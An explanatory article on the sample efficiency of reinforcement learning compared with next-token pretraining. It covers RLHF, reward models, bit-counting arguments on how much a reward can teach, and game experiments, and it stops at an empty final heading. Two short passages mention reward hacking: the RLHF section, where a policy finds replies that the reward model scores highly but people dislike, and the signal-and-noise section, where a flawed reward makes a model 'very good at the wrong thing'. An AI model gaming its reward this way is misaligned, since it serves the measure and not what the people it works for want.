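# Sample efficiency of reinforcement learning and language modelling, and what it means for interactive assistants

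## What counts as a sample, and how the two kinds of training learn

Sample efficiency measures how few samples a learning system needs to reach a given level of performance. A sample is one unit of training experience, and its size depends on the kind of training. In language modelling, where a system learns to predict text, a sample is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does, a sample is usually one episode (or rollout), which is a complete, scored attempt at a task. A game of chess is an episode, and so is a chatbot's answer to a maths problem, even if the answer is ten thousand tokens long. When a person has to give the score, the most expensive sample is one human judgement.

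Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a neural network, the model, on trillions of tokens of text, and then adjust it by reinforcement learning on far fewer episodes. The two stages use nearly the same mathematics, but they differ in who wrote the text and how often the model receives a correction.

### One step of next-token prediction

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". A language model turns it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a half-trained model gives 60 per cent to "Sydney" and 30 per cent to "Canberra", and spreads the last 10 per cent over everything else. (Assume that each city's name is a single token.) The prompt came from a web page, and the next word on that page is "Canberra". The loss, which is the number that training tries to lower, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true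 token:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{true token}) = -\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$$

At 90 per cent for "Canberra" the loss would have been 0.11, and at 1 per cent it would have been 4.61.

The training program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each of the model's weights to reduce the loss. At the model's output, the resulting update raises the score of "Canberra" in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, lowers "Sydney" in proportion to 0.6, and lowers every other token in proportion to the probability it held. So one token of text corrects the whole distribution. The model did not have to guess "Canberra" to learn it, and the lower the probability it gave the right token, the more the update raises that token's score. The next token provides another correction, and nobody has to label the text.

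### One step of policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model gets the same prompt, but no web page supplies the continuation. The model writes its own, drawing one token at a time from its probabilities, and receives a score when the reply is finished. The model is called the policy, the term for what chooses actions. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, the state is the text so far, an action is the production of one token, and an episode is a full answer.

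Say the reply is "Canberra, the country's largest city", and a checking program that looks only for the word "Canberra" returns a reward of 1. Training should now raise the expected reward, which is the reward of each possible reply *y* to the prompt *x*, weighted by the probability π that the model gives to that reply. The derivation that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out rests on one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. That gives

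$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The quantity inside the sum is the same log-probability that appears in the next-token loss. Pretraining applies it, with a weight of one, to text that somebody else wrote; policy gradient applies it to the model's own text, with the reward as the weight. The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from anything that produces numbers, including a person's opinion or a unit test.

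The correction in the second equation is crude because one reward multiplies the whole sum, pushing every token of the reply in the same direction. "Canberra" becomes more likely, and so does "largest", which is false. Working out which actions earned the reward is called credit assignment, and this method does none within a single reply. It relies on averages instead. Other endings that follow "Canberra" get the same push when they are sampled, and over many attempts those pushes cancel. Lambert notes that some algorithms do better. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to estimate a separate value at each token, which requires keeping another large model in memory.

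In practice the weight is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. A common method is to sample several replies to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. If two replies out of eight name Canberra, the average is 0.25, so the two correct replies get an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight name Sydney, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would have no successes in about 92 per cent of its groups of eight. In next-token prediction, by contrast, the correction is strongest when the model gives the right answer a very low probability.

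The formula also requires averaging over replies from the current model, which affects the cost of training. These replies are called on-policy data. After an update, earlier replies no longer qualify because they are samples from a different model. PPO and related methods can reuse them to a limited extent by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with a cap on the ratio. Web pages, by contrast, can be used to train any later model.

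### From raw text to an assistant

Developers combine these two kinds of step in a fairly standard order. They start with pretraining, which is next-token prediction over a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to example answers, so each token of a good answer still provides its own correction.

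The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT at the company OpenAI. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number *r*, with the loss

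$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring reply. Finally, PPO trained the model on fresh prompts, using scores from the reward model. A penalty for drifting away from the SFT model limited reward hacking, in which the policy finds replies that the reward model scores highly but people would not like.

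The last stage replaces the learned judge with a verifiable reward, which a program can compute by checking, for example, whether the final answer matches the known answer, the code passes its tests, or the reply stays within the word limit. Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from this stage.

Commercial developers seldom publish how much data they used in each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for every stage of one version of the Allen Institute for AI's open model, which has 32 billion weights and reasons at length before answering.

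| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | none new; started from GPT-3 | 5.5 trillion |
| Example answers (SFT) | 12,725, from human labellers | 2,253,916, largely from other models |
| Preference data | rankings by people on 33,207 prompts | 200,000 pairs, with no human choice |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 31,144 | 104,869 |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | 256,000 | 768,000 |

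The last figure for Olmo is the product of 750 training steps, 128 prompts per step and eight replies per prompt. The model generated more replies than this, because the trainers discarded groups in which all eight replies earned the same reward. A program could check the replies to about four fifths of the prompts. The rest were general chat, and another language model judged those replies.

A preference label is one person's choice between two replies. A ranking of four replies yields six such pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so InstructGPT's reward model saw roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. But the pairs were not independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they treated each prompt's ranking as one unit instead. No person chose between the replies in Olmo's 200,000 pairs. For each prompt, Ettinger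 and colleagues took one reply from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, and assumed that the first was better. They also skipped the reward model and used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the pairs themselves.

### Three costs

"Needs less data" can therefore mean that a method needs less data produced by people for training (such as example answers, rankings and corrections), fewer episodes of interaction with an environment or a user, or less computation. A method can reduce one of these and increase another, and people often claim sample efficiency without saying which one they mean.

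To train InstructGPT's reward model, for example, labellers ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 replies, about as many as the 256,000 episodes in one reinforcement learning run. For a single run, the reward model therefore saved little or no labelling compared with having people score each episode directly. But Ouyang and colleagues used the same reward model for policies of three sizes, each in two variants, so one set of rankings was enough to score about 1.5 million episodes. This made training more efficient in human labels. It did not reduce the number of episodes per run, and it increased computation because a network with six billion weights had to read every reply.

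Olmo's preference pairs take the same trade-off further. Each pair requires almost no human effort, not counting any human judgement that went into the strong model that supplied the better replies.

The gap between the two kinds of training also looks larger or smaller depending on whether one counts samples or computation. Olmo's pretraining had about seven million tokens for every rollout in its reinforcement learning. In total, though, pretraining used only perhaps 36 times as much computation. Its main phase took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 processor-days. The reinforcement learning took about five days on 224 processors, or roughly 1,100 processor-days. Rollouts take a lot of computation because the model has to write them one token at a time, and Olmo's averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Ettinger and colleagues report that writing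 replies used about five times as much computation as learning from them, and that the machines doing the learning stood idle 75 per cent of the time.

The same run later continued for another 21 days, from 750 steps to 2,300, with no new prompts or example answers. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The score on a chat benchmark fell by five points. The extra training used four times as much computation as the original run.

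### A conversation as an episode

Each episode so far has consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where each pull is a complete game. Lambert points out that many implementations go further and treat the entire reply as one action. This setup is reasonable for a maths problem, but it leaves out most of what happens when an assistant is in use.

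Someone asks an assistant for a week of dinner plans, and it immediately writes seven recipes. The person mentions a nut allergy, and the assistant revises the recipes. The person then asks for something cheaper, the assistant revises again, and the person closes the window. The choice that mattered most in this episode may have been the first one, to write recipes before asking any questions. The horizon, the number of actions between a choice and the reward that reflects it, now covers the whole exchange.

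While a model writes a single reply, the next state is fully determined by the existing text and the new token. Once the reply is sent, the next state depends on the user, who may be patient or in a hurry and who reacts to the assistant's wording.

A conversation also can't be rerun from the same point. Sampling eight replies to one prompt works for a maths problem because the problem stays the same between attempts. A developer with a log of the dinner conversation can generate eight versions of the second reply, but can't find out how that person would have answered seven of them. The most authentic feedback therefore comes without the baseline that made policy gradient less noisy.

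Users often don't say whether they got what they wanted. Someone who closed the window may have been satisfied or may have given up, and the log looks the same in both cases. Asking a third party to judge only partly solves this. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

Training data for chat models has mostly avoided these difficulties. Ettinger and colleagues included 10,000 multi-turn conversations among the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for the version of Olmo 3 meant for everyday chat. Language models generated the conversations, and the two versions in each pair differed only in the last turn, because differences across several turns would have made it unclear which version was better. These pairs can teach a model to write a better third reply, but not whether asking a question in the first turn would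 have made the third unnecessary.

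## Theory: how much a reward can tell a model

Information theory measures feedback in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event to which a model gave probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. This quantity is called the event's surprise, and it is larger for less likely events. The next-token loss is the surprise in different units. The model that gave "Canberra" 30 per cent had a loss of 1.20, which is 1.74 bits.

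A pass/fail reward gives a model at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode is. In 2025 several writers concluded from this that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to get information into a language model. Their arithmetic is sound apart from one mistaken comparison, but it is less clear how much the number of bits matters.

### Bits per token and bits per episode

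The philosopher Toby Ord set out the best-known version of the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It starts with pretraining, where a language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000. Picking one item from a list of that size takes about 16 bits, which is the most information a token can carry. A model that has learned only how common each token is can still gain about 11 bits from each one. For most of pretraining, though, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that the model can gain only about 3 bits from it.

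A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit, and the model has to write a whole episode to get it. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an episode of mathematical reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model with public weights, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME competition and a later version used 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed at over a million. Dividing the two rates gives

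$$\frac{3 \text{ bits per token}}{1 \text{ bit per } 10^4 \text{ tokens}} = 30{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3 \text{ bits per token}}{1 \text{ bit per } 10^6 \text{ tokens}} = 3{,}000{,}000$$

Ord's summary gives a looser range, a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. At 3 bits per token, a factor of 1,000 means episodes of about 330 tokens, so the low end applies to short answers rather than long reasoning.

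These ratios are based on token counts, but some tokens take more processor time than others. The Olmo 3 figures in the previous section allow a rough comparison by processor time. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each, took about 40,700 processor-days, which works out to about 400 million bits per processor-day. The 768,000 rollouts supplied at most 768,000 bits in about 1,100 processor-days, or at most about 700 bits per processor-day. The ratio is nearly 600,000, about 20 times what the token count alone would give for episodes of 10,000 tokens. The difference arises because the model writes replies one token at a time, on machines that are often idle.

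The figures above concern computation. The count for human-supplied data is different because it does not depend on the length of the episode. One preference label carries at most 1 bit. A full ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs but carries at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, which is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that the pairs were not independent evidence. A labeller who instead writes a 200-token example answer supplies around 600 bits at Ord's rate, although many of those bits concern the labeller's choice of words.

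### How the pass rate changes the count

One bit per episode is a best case, which holds only when the model passes half the time. A second calculation lets the pass rate vary. It splits efficiency into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{computation}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{computation}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

Long episodes reduce the first factor. The second depends on the pass rate *p*. A model that sees the correct answer, having given it probability *p*, receives log₂(1/*p*) bits. A model that sees only a score receives, on average,

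$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

This is the surprise of a pass and the surprise of a fail, each weighted by how often it happens.

| Pass rate | Bits from the revealed answer | Bits from a pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

An untrained model would pick the right next token about once in 100,000 tries. If we trained it by marking each guess right or wrong, nearly every mark would be "wrong", and would carry almost no information because that result was almost certain anyway. This is why nobody teaches a model to write English this way.

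Charts of this comparison often put the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, which confines the range where scores are informative to a small part of the chart, at the end of training. This scale is based on the assumption that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. If each tenfold fall in the failure rate takes the same amount instead, pass rates from 0 to 90 per cent occupy a single step of the scale, and very low pass rates take up almost none of the chart.

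A pass/fail score gives the most information, 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. The information falls slowly as tasks get harder, so a pass rate of 1 in 4 still gives 0.81 bits, and 1 in 8 gives 0.54. A curriculum that makes tasks harder as the model improves keeps the pass rate in this range. Self-play does this automatically, because a player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games at any level of skill.

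Without such measures, many episodes provide no learning signal. On a set of short Python problems, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that every reply in a group earned the same reward in 74 per cent of training groups, which makes every advantage in those groups zero. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the pass rate near 50 per cent. They sampled eight attempts at each task. When only one or two succeeded, the model made new attempts starting partway through one of its own successes. When six or seven succeeded, the new attempts started partway through a failure. A controller adjusted how much of the earlier attempt was reused to keep the pass rate near the target, and only the newly written part counted towards the update.

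On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, a model with 14 billion weights reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and one with 32 billion weights did so in 173 hours instead of 268. Some of the saving came from replaying text that the model would otherwise have generated. A smaller experiment on mathematics added the two halves of the method one at a time. Training scores peaked after 211 steps with the ordinary method, after 186 when only the hard tasks got a head start, and after 110 when the easy tasks also got a handicap. Zhu and colleagues averaged eight evaluations of each model but did not repeat the training runs, so the exact speed-ups are uncertain.

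Zhu and colleagues also caution that the 50 per cent target applies to the reward signal, not to the whole curriculum. The tasks most worth learning may be those the model rarely solves. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, cites work in which maximising the logarithm of the pass rate beat a standard method when many prompts started out very hard. If *p* is the pass rate, the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so a success on a task with a pass rate of 1 in 100 counts fifty times as much as a success on a task with a pass rate of 1 in 2.

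### Comparing a score with an answer

The last row of the table can't be a fair comparison, because the score seems to carry three times as much information as the answer at a pass rate of 90 per cent. Anyone who knows the answer and can read the reply can work out the score, so on average the score can't give any information beyond what the answer gives.

The comparison is wrong because the two columns measure different things. The middle column gives the surprise when the correct answer is the one the model thought 90 per cent likely, while the right-hand column gives an average over outcomes. A fair comparison would average over outcomes in both columns.

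Suppose a model gives Sydney 60 per cent, Canberra 30 per cent and Melbourne 10 per cent, and suppose these are also the true odds that each is correct. Revealing the answer supplies 1.30 bits on average. With a pass/fail score, the model first has to commit to a guess. The score then carries 0.97 bits if the guess was Sydney, 0.88 if it was Canberra and 0.47 if it was Melbourne. Averaged over the guesses the model would make, that is 0.89 bits. In general, for a true answer *A*, a reply *y* and a score *r* that depends only on those two,

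$$I(A; r \mid y) = H(r \mid y) \le H(A)$$

where *I* is the information that the score gives about the answer and *H* is the average surprise. The two sides are equal when only two answers are possible, because ruling out one of them identifies the other. With three or more, a fail leaves several candidates.

The correction overturns only the claim that scores carry more information than answers once the model is good enough. If the model considers *N* answers equally likely, its pass rate is 1 in *N* and the right answer is equally surprising whichever one it is. The first three rows of the table, for 100,000, 100 and 2 possible answers, are then exactly right.

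A small self-published experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, illustrates how learning by guessing slows as the number of options grows. A simple network had to memorise one number out of *N*. When training revealed the number, the network learned it in 2 episodes regardless of *N*. With right-or-wrong rewards, it took 19 episodes for *N* = 10, 129 for *N* = 100 and 599 for *N* = 500. If every reward had carried a full bit, seven rewards would have been enough for 100 numbers, as in a game of twenty questions where each question halves the possibilities. The reward for guessing a single number carries only 0.08 bits at the start, and the 129 episodes measured are much closer to what that rate implies.

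By the same accounting, fine-tuning a model on its own successful replies supplies little information per attempt. This is supervised training with a correction on every token, but it doesn't supply thousands of bits per reply, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is that the reply passed. At a pass rate of 1 in 100, a success carries 6.6 bits and takes about 100 attempts to find, which is 0.066 bits per attempt. That is slightly less than policy gradient could use, because fine-tuning on successes discards the failures.

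The inequality also shows that counting bits about the answer leaves out what the model learns to do with them. With a verifiable reward, the checking program usually has an answer key. A developer could instead train the model to predict those answers directly, which would give it at least as much information about them. For a competition problem whose answer is 204, that mostly teaches the model to write "204". Rewarding whole replies supplies less information about the answer but applies it to the working that led to the answer.

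### Where the one-bit limit comes from

The claim that policy gradient gains O(1) bits per episode, an amount that doesn't grow with the episode's length, comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They were studying when low-rank adaptation (LoRA) works as well as training the entire model. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra weights beside them, which saves memory.

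For reinforcement learning on maths problems, LoRA did as well as full training even at its smallest standard setting, which adds about 3 million weights to a model of 8 billion. "LoRA Without Regret" explains this by counting bits. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each gives 320,000 episodes. Each episode supplies at most one bit, so there are at most 320,000 bits to store, and the smallest version of LoRA has almost ten times that many weights. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without example answers, supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

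The derivation treats the reward function as the unknown that the model is trying to learn about. A policy gradient update *G* is the product of the direction that makes the reply more likely and the advantage, which is a single number. The model samples its reply before anyone scores it, so the direction contains no new information about the reward function. Everything new comes through the advantage:

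$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage}) \lesssim \log_2 B$$

where *B* is the number of distinct values that the advantage can take. The update has billions of components, but multiplying all of them by the same number doesn't create more information about the task. If no reply ever earns a reward, the advantage never varies and the bound falls to zero.

For problems with a single correct answer, even 320,000 bits is an overestimate. Thirty-two attempts can produce at most 32 different final answers, and either one of them is right or none is. The scores therefore distinguish between at most 33 possibilities, which is about 5 bits per problem, or roughly 50,000 bits in total.

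The derivation assumes that the model receives one score at the end of an episode. If a program or a person checked every step, each check could provide up to one bit, and the total could grow with the length of the episode. Thinking Machines therefore describe the limit as a feature of policy gradient methods rather than of reinforcement learning in general. Other algorithms train the model to predict what its environment will do next, so it can learn from every observation.

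More detailed scores don't automatically help. A reward stored as a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. In the number-memorising experiment, a reward for getting closer to the target made learning far slower. The network needed 7,004 episodes for *N* = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 for *N* = 100, apparently because it got stuck on answers that earned partial credit. Experiments on language models with richer feedback, covered later, have had better results.

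### How much of the information a model keeps

Ord points out that a model may learn less than the maximum information its training can supply, but argues that pretraining comes close to that maximum. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. It could therefore store about 3 bits per token, which is as much as each token supplies.

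The estimate assumes that a model can use all of the roughly 30 bits that represent each weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured how much random detail models of the GPT family could memorise and found about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate GPT-4 could keep only about 0.36 bits per token of training text, so most of what pretraining supplies must go unused. This shrinks the gap with reinforcement learning by a factor of eight, but 0.36 bits per token is still 3,600 times one bit per 10,000 tokens.

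Reinforcement learning can also leave most of its information unused. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while changing only 13 numbers, which a fixed random mapping turned into adjustments across the network. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 episodes in total, so the update could retain at most about one bit for every 430 rewards.

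If 208 bits are enough for most of the improvement, then a limit of one bit per episode hardly constrains training on this task, and the thousands of bits available from an example answer are far more than the task requires.

### Signal and noise

Practitioners have found that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes in as few as ten. Ten updates of pretraining have no noticeable effect. Counting the bits in the training signal would predict that reinforcement learning needs more updates than pretraining, so this way of comparing them must be missing something.

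One explanation is that a reward gives information about the goal itself, while the next token of a web page gives information about what somebody happened to write, most of which has nothing to do with any particular task. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a worked solution wants it to learn the reasoning, but the loss also trains it to reproduce the variable names, layout and phrasing. The information about reasoning is mixed with a much larger amount of information that doesn't help the model solve problems.

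Morris and colleagues make this argument using the training equations. In policy gradient, all the useful information is in the rewards, which supply at most *k* bits for *k* replies to a prompt. Features of a reply that affect the reward correlate with it, while irrelevant features don't. As the model samples more replies, the updates' effects on the relevant features add up, and their effects on the others cancel out. Supervised training has no reward to separate the useful tokens in an example answer from the incidental ones, so it has to treat them all as equally important.

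Their experiment partly supports this. With 13 adjustable numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached 83 per cent and reinforcement learning reached 91. With 120, they reached 84 and 95. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning, as expected if it uses most of its capacity on incidental detail. But the supervised examples came from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The model, from the Qwen family, may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Models from the Llama family needed larger updates.

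*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a more precise way to draw the distinction. It separates the information in data into a random part, which no amount of study would make predictable, and a structural part, which a learner with limited computation can extract and reuse. A telephone number in a web page, for example, has many bits of random information. The ordinary count of bits per token includes both parts.

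The signal-to-noise account can also explain why the loss drops sharply, over a few hundred or a few thousand steps, when developers lower the learning rate (the size of each update) near the end of a long pretraining run. Smaller updates average over more data, which reduces the noise and lets the model make finer adjustments that the noise had been disrupting. On this view, reinforcement learning does something similar for one task. Lowering the learning rate improves next-token prediction a little across thousands of subjects, while reinforcement learning concentrates the improvement on whatever the reward measures. Other abilities barely change or get slightly worse, which would explain why models trained this way can be excellent at competition problems but unreliable at related work.

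Ord reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Ord conjectures that reinforcement learning gives models deep ability in the tasks developers choose, but that they will lack breadth because it provides fewer bits of information. Ord also accepts that some bits are more valuable than others, since success at a task is nearly always worth knowing about and the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom is.

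Learning from the reward is also noisy. The single bit is about the goal, but policy gradient spreads it over every token of the reply, useful or not. The explanation also assumes that the reward measures what people want. When it doesn't, the same concentration of signal makes a model very good at the wrong thing. Nobody has yet measured the two signal-to-noise ratios across a range of tasks, so the main evidence for the explanation is that it fits facts people already knew.

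### Why the base model matters

A few hundred well-aimed bits can only help a model that already has nearly everything else it needs. They might be enough to make a model check its arithmetic before answering, but not to teach it English, which takes a vast number of separate facts. Learners that start from nothing, such as the game-playing systems in the next section, have to get everything they need to know from the reward.

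Developers prepare for this with mid-training, which is further next-token prediction on text that resembles the target tasks. Mid-training raises the pass rate, so that some attempts succeed and the rewards vary. It also reduces how much reinforcement learning has to change the model.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a version of this dependence for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. Let α be the probability that the base model gives to the correct reply. To raise it to 1 − ε, a variant of policy gradient needs on the order of

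$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

scored replies, up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. No method can do much better under the same assumptions. A base model that succeeds once in 100 attempts therefore needs about ten times as many scored replies to get going as one that succeeds once in ten.

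A score given only at the end of a reply is of little use when the base model is no better than chance. If a reply has 20 tokens with ten options for each, a random guess gets the whole reply right once in 10²⁰ attempts, so the score will almost always be a fail. If a checker instead confirms each token as the model produces it, the model needs about ten tries per token, or 200 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the reply when scores come only at the end, but grows only linearly with a score at every step. In their simulations, replies that started with almost no probability remained that unlikely when rewards came only at the end, and became more likely when rewards came at every step.

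*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with small models in an artificial sequence-writing task. Sparse rewards could not take a model beyond the limits of the base model, but a sufficiently dense and accurate reward taught it behaviour that the base model had almost no probability of producing. This is evidence against the common view that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model learned in pretraining. It is still unsettled when pass/fail rewards are enough for real tasks and when richer supervision is necessary, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists this question among the field's open problems.

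### Choosing which information to get

The calculations so far treat information as arriving at a fixed rate, but an agent that interacts with its environment has some control over what it finds out. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory around this control, starting from the observation that information matters to the agent only as a means to reward.

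One example from Lu and colleagues is a set of coins with unknown biases. Suppose there are 100 coins and the agent earns a reward for every head. Learning each coin's chance of heads to three decimal places would take about 10 bits per coin, or 1,000 in total. But the agent only has to know which coin is best, which takes 6.6 bits. They call what is worth knowing the "learning target". A well-chosen target leaves out details that would not change what the agent does.

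An agent may also have to give up reward to gain information, because an action that teaches it something may earn less than the action it currently thinks best. The information ratio measures this trade-off as the square of the reward the agent expects to give up, divided by the bits it gains about the target. A low ratio means the agent gives up little reward for the information it gains. The total reward the agent can expect to lose is at most the square root of the product of this ratio, the number of bits in the target and the number of time steps. Two agents that receive the same number of bits can therefore lose very different amounts of reward while learning.

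In another of their examples, someone asks how to replace a light bulb and the agent considers asking about the wattage. Asking delays the answer by one turn, but the agent learns from the reply which advice is relevant, well before anyone scores the conversation. In the dinner-planning conversation, "I have a nut allergy" also carries more than one bit of information, and it came without a reward. Standard policy gradient training gives the model such a message as context for its next reply, but corrects the weights using only the score at the end.

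## Experiments in games: learning from reward alone

A program that learns a video game from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn nearly everything about the game by playing it. Researchers can count every action, repeat runs, and change one feature of a game at a time. This lets them measure cleanly how much experience a program needs to learn from reward without pretraining. They can also separate the difficulty of finding a reward in the first place from the difficulty of working out which actions earned it.

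### Finding the first reward

Suppose a lock takes ten choices in a row, with four options each time. It opens only if all ten are right, and it gives no sign of progress before the end. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so choosing at random takes about a million attempts on average. A policy gradient learner does no better at first, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Each extra step multiplies the average number of attempts by four, so a 20-step lock would take about a trillion.

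One demonstration is enough to solve the problem, because a recording of somebody opening the lock gives the right choice at each of the ten steps, and supervised training can copy those choices.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a demonstration differently, to supply starting points for reinforcement learning. Their program begins its first episodes near the end of the recording. On the lock, it would start with nine correct choices already made, so one attempt in four would succeed. Once the program has learned the last step, the starting point moves back by one, and it again has a one-in-four chance of finding the missing choice. Finding all ten would take about 40 attempts, or about 220 individual choices, since later attempts start further back. The number of choices grows with the square of the lock's length, whereas with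 random trying it grows exponentially. Salimans and Chen measured both growth rates on a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where one of the two possible moves at each step leads to a fall.

They then applied the method to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. To reach even the first key, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. With only one recording of a person playing, about 15 minutes long, the program reached a score of 74,500, slightly above the 71,500 in the recording. But it played about 50 billion frames to get there, or about 26 years of play at 60 frames a second. The result was also fragile. When the researchers made the program repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000.

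The program in *Go-Explore* (2019) finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge without a human demonstration. It kept a record of the situations it had reached, returned to one of them and explored from there, so it did not have to rely on luck to repeat the early steps. It took an average of 640 million frames, or about four months of play, to finish the level, excluding the runs that had not finished it after 1.2 billion frames.

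### Working out which action earned it

Once rewards arrive, the learner has to decide which actions to credit. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measured how much harder this makes learning, using a task in which the correct credit is known. At every step, the program receives a random handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, and names it. It immediately earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The digits are independent, so each action affects only its own reward.

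Hilton and colleagues then deliberately made the training algorithm credit each action with later rewards too, shrinking them by a factor γ for every step of delay:

$$\text{credit}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

Here *h* is the horizon. At *h* = 1, γ is zero and each action gets credit only for its own reward. At *h* = 256, γ is about 0.992, so the credit for naming one digit includes the program's luck on hundreds of others. Everything after the first term is noise, and its variance is the sum of a geometric series:

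$$(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots)\,\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(h + \tfrac{1}{h} - 2\right)\text{Var}(r)$$

This extra variance is zero at *h* = 1 and almost proportional to *h* when *h* is large. It adds to the variance that the gradient would have anyway, so the total rises linearly with *h* from a value above zero. Averaging over twice as many samples halves the variance, so the number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should also rise linearly with *h*.

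To test this, Hilton and colleagues trained networks of different sizes with ten horizons from 1 to 256, and counted the interactions each needed to label 99 per cent of the training digits correctly. The counts closely followed straight lines, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, lengthening the horizon reduced the count. They suspect badly tuned training settings caused this.

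Longer tasks can therefore require more data for two reasons, exploration and credit assignment. On the lock, the data needed for exploration grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the digit task, the data needed for credit assignment grows only in proportion to the horizon, and lengthening a short horizon may add little if the task is already noisy. However, this linear growth depends on the steps being independent, which they seldom are in a real game. The digit task also requires no exploration, because every guess is scored immediately.

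### Scaling laws for learning from scratch

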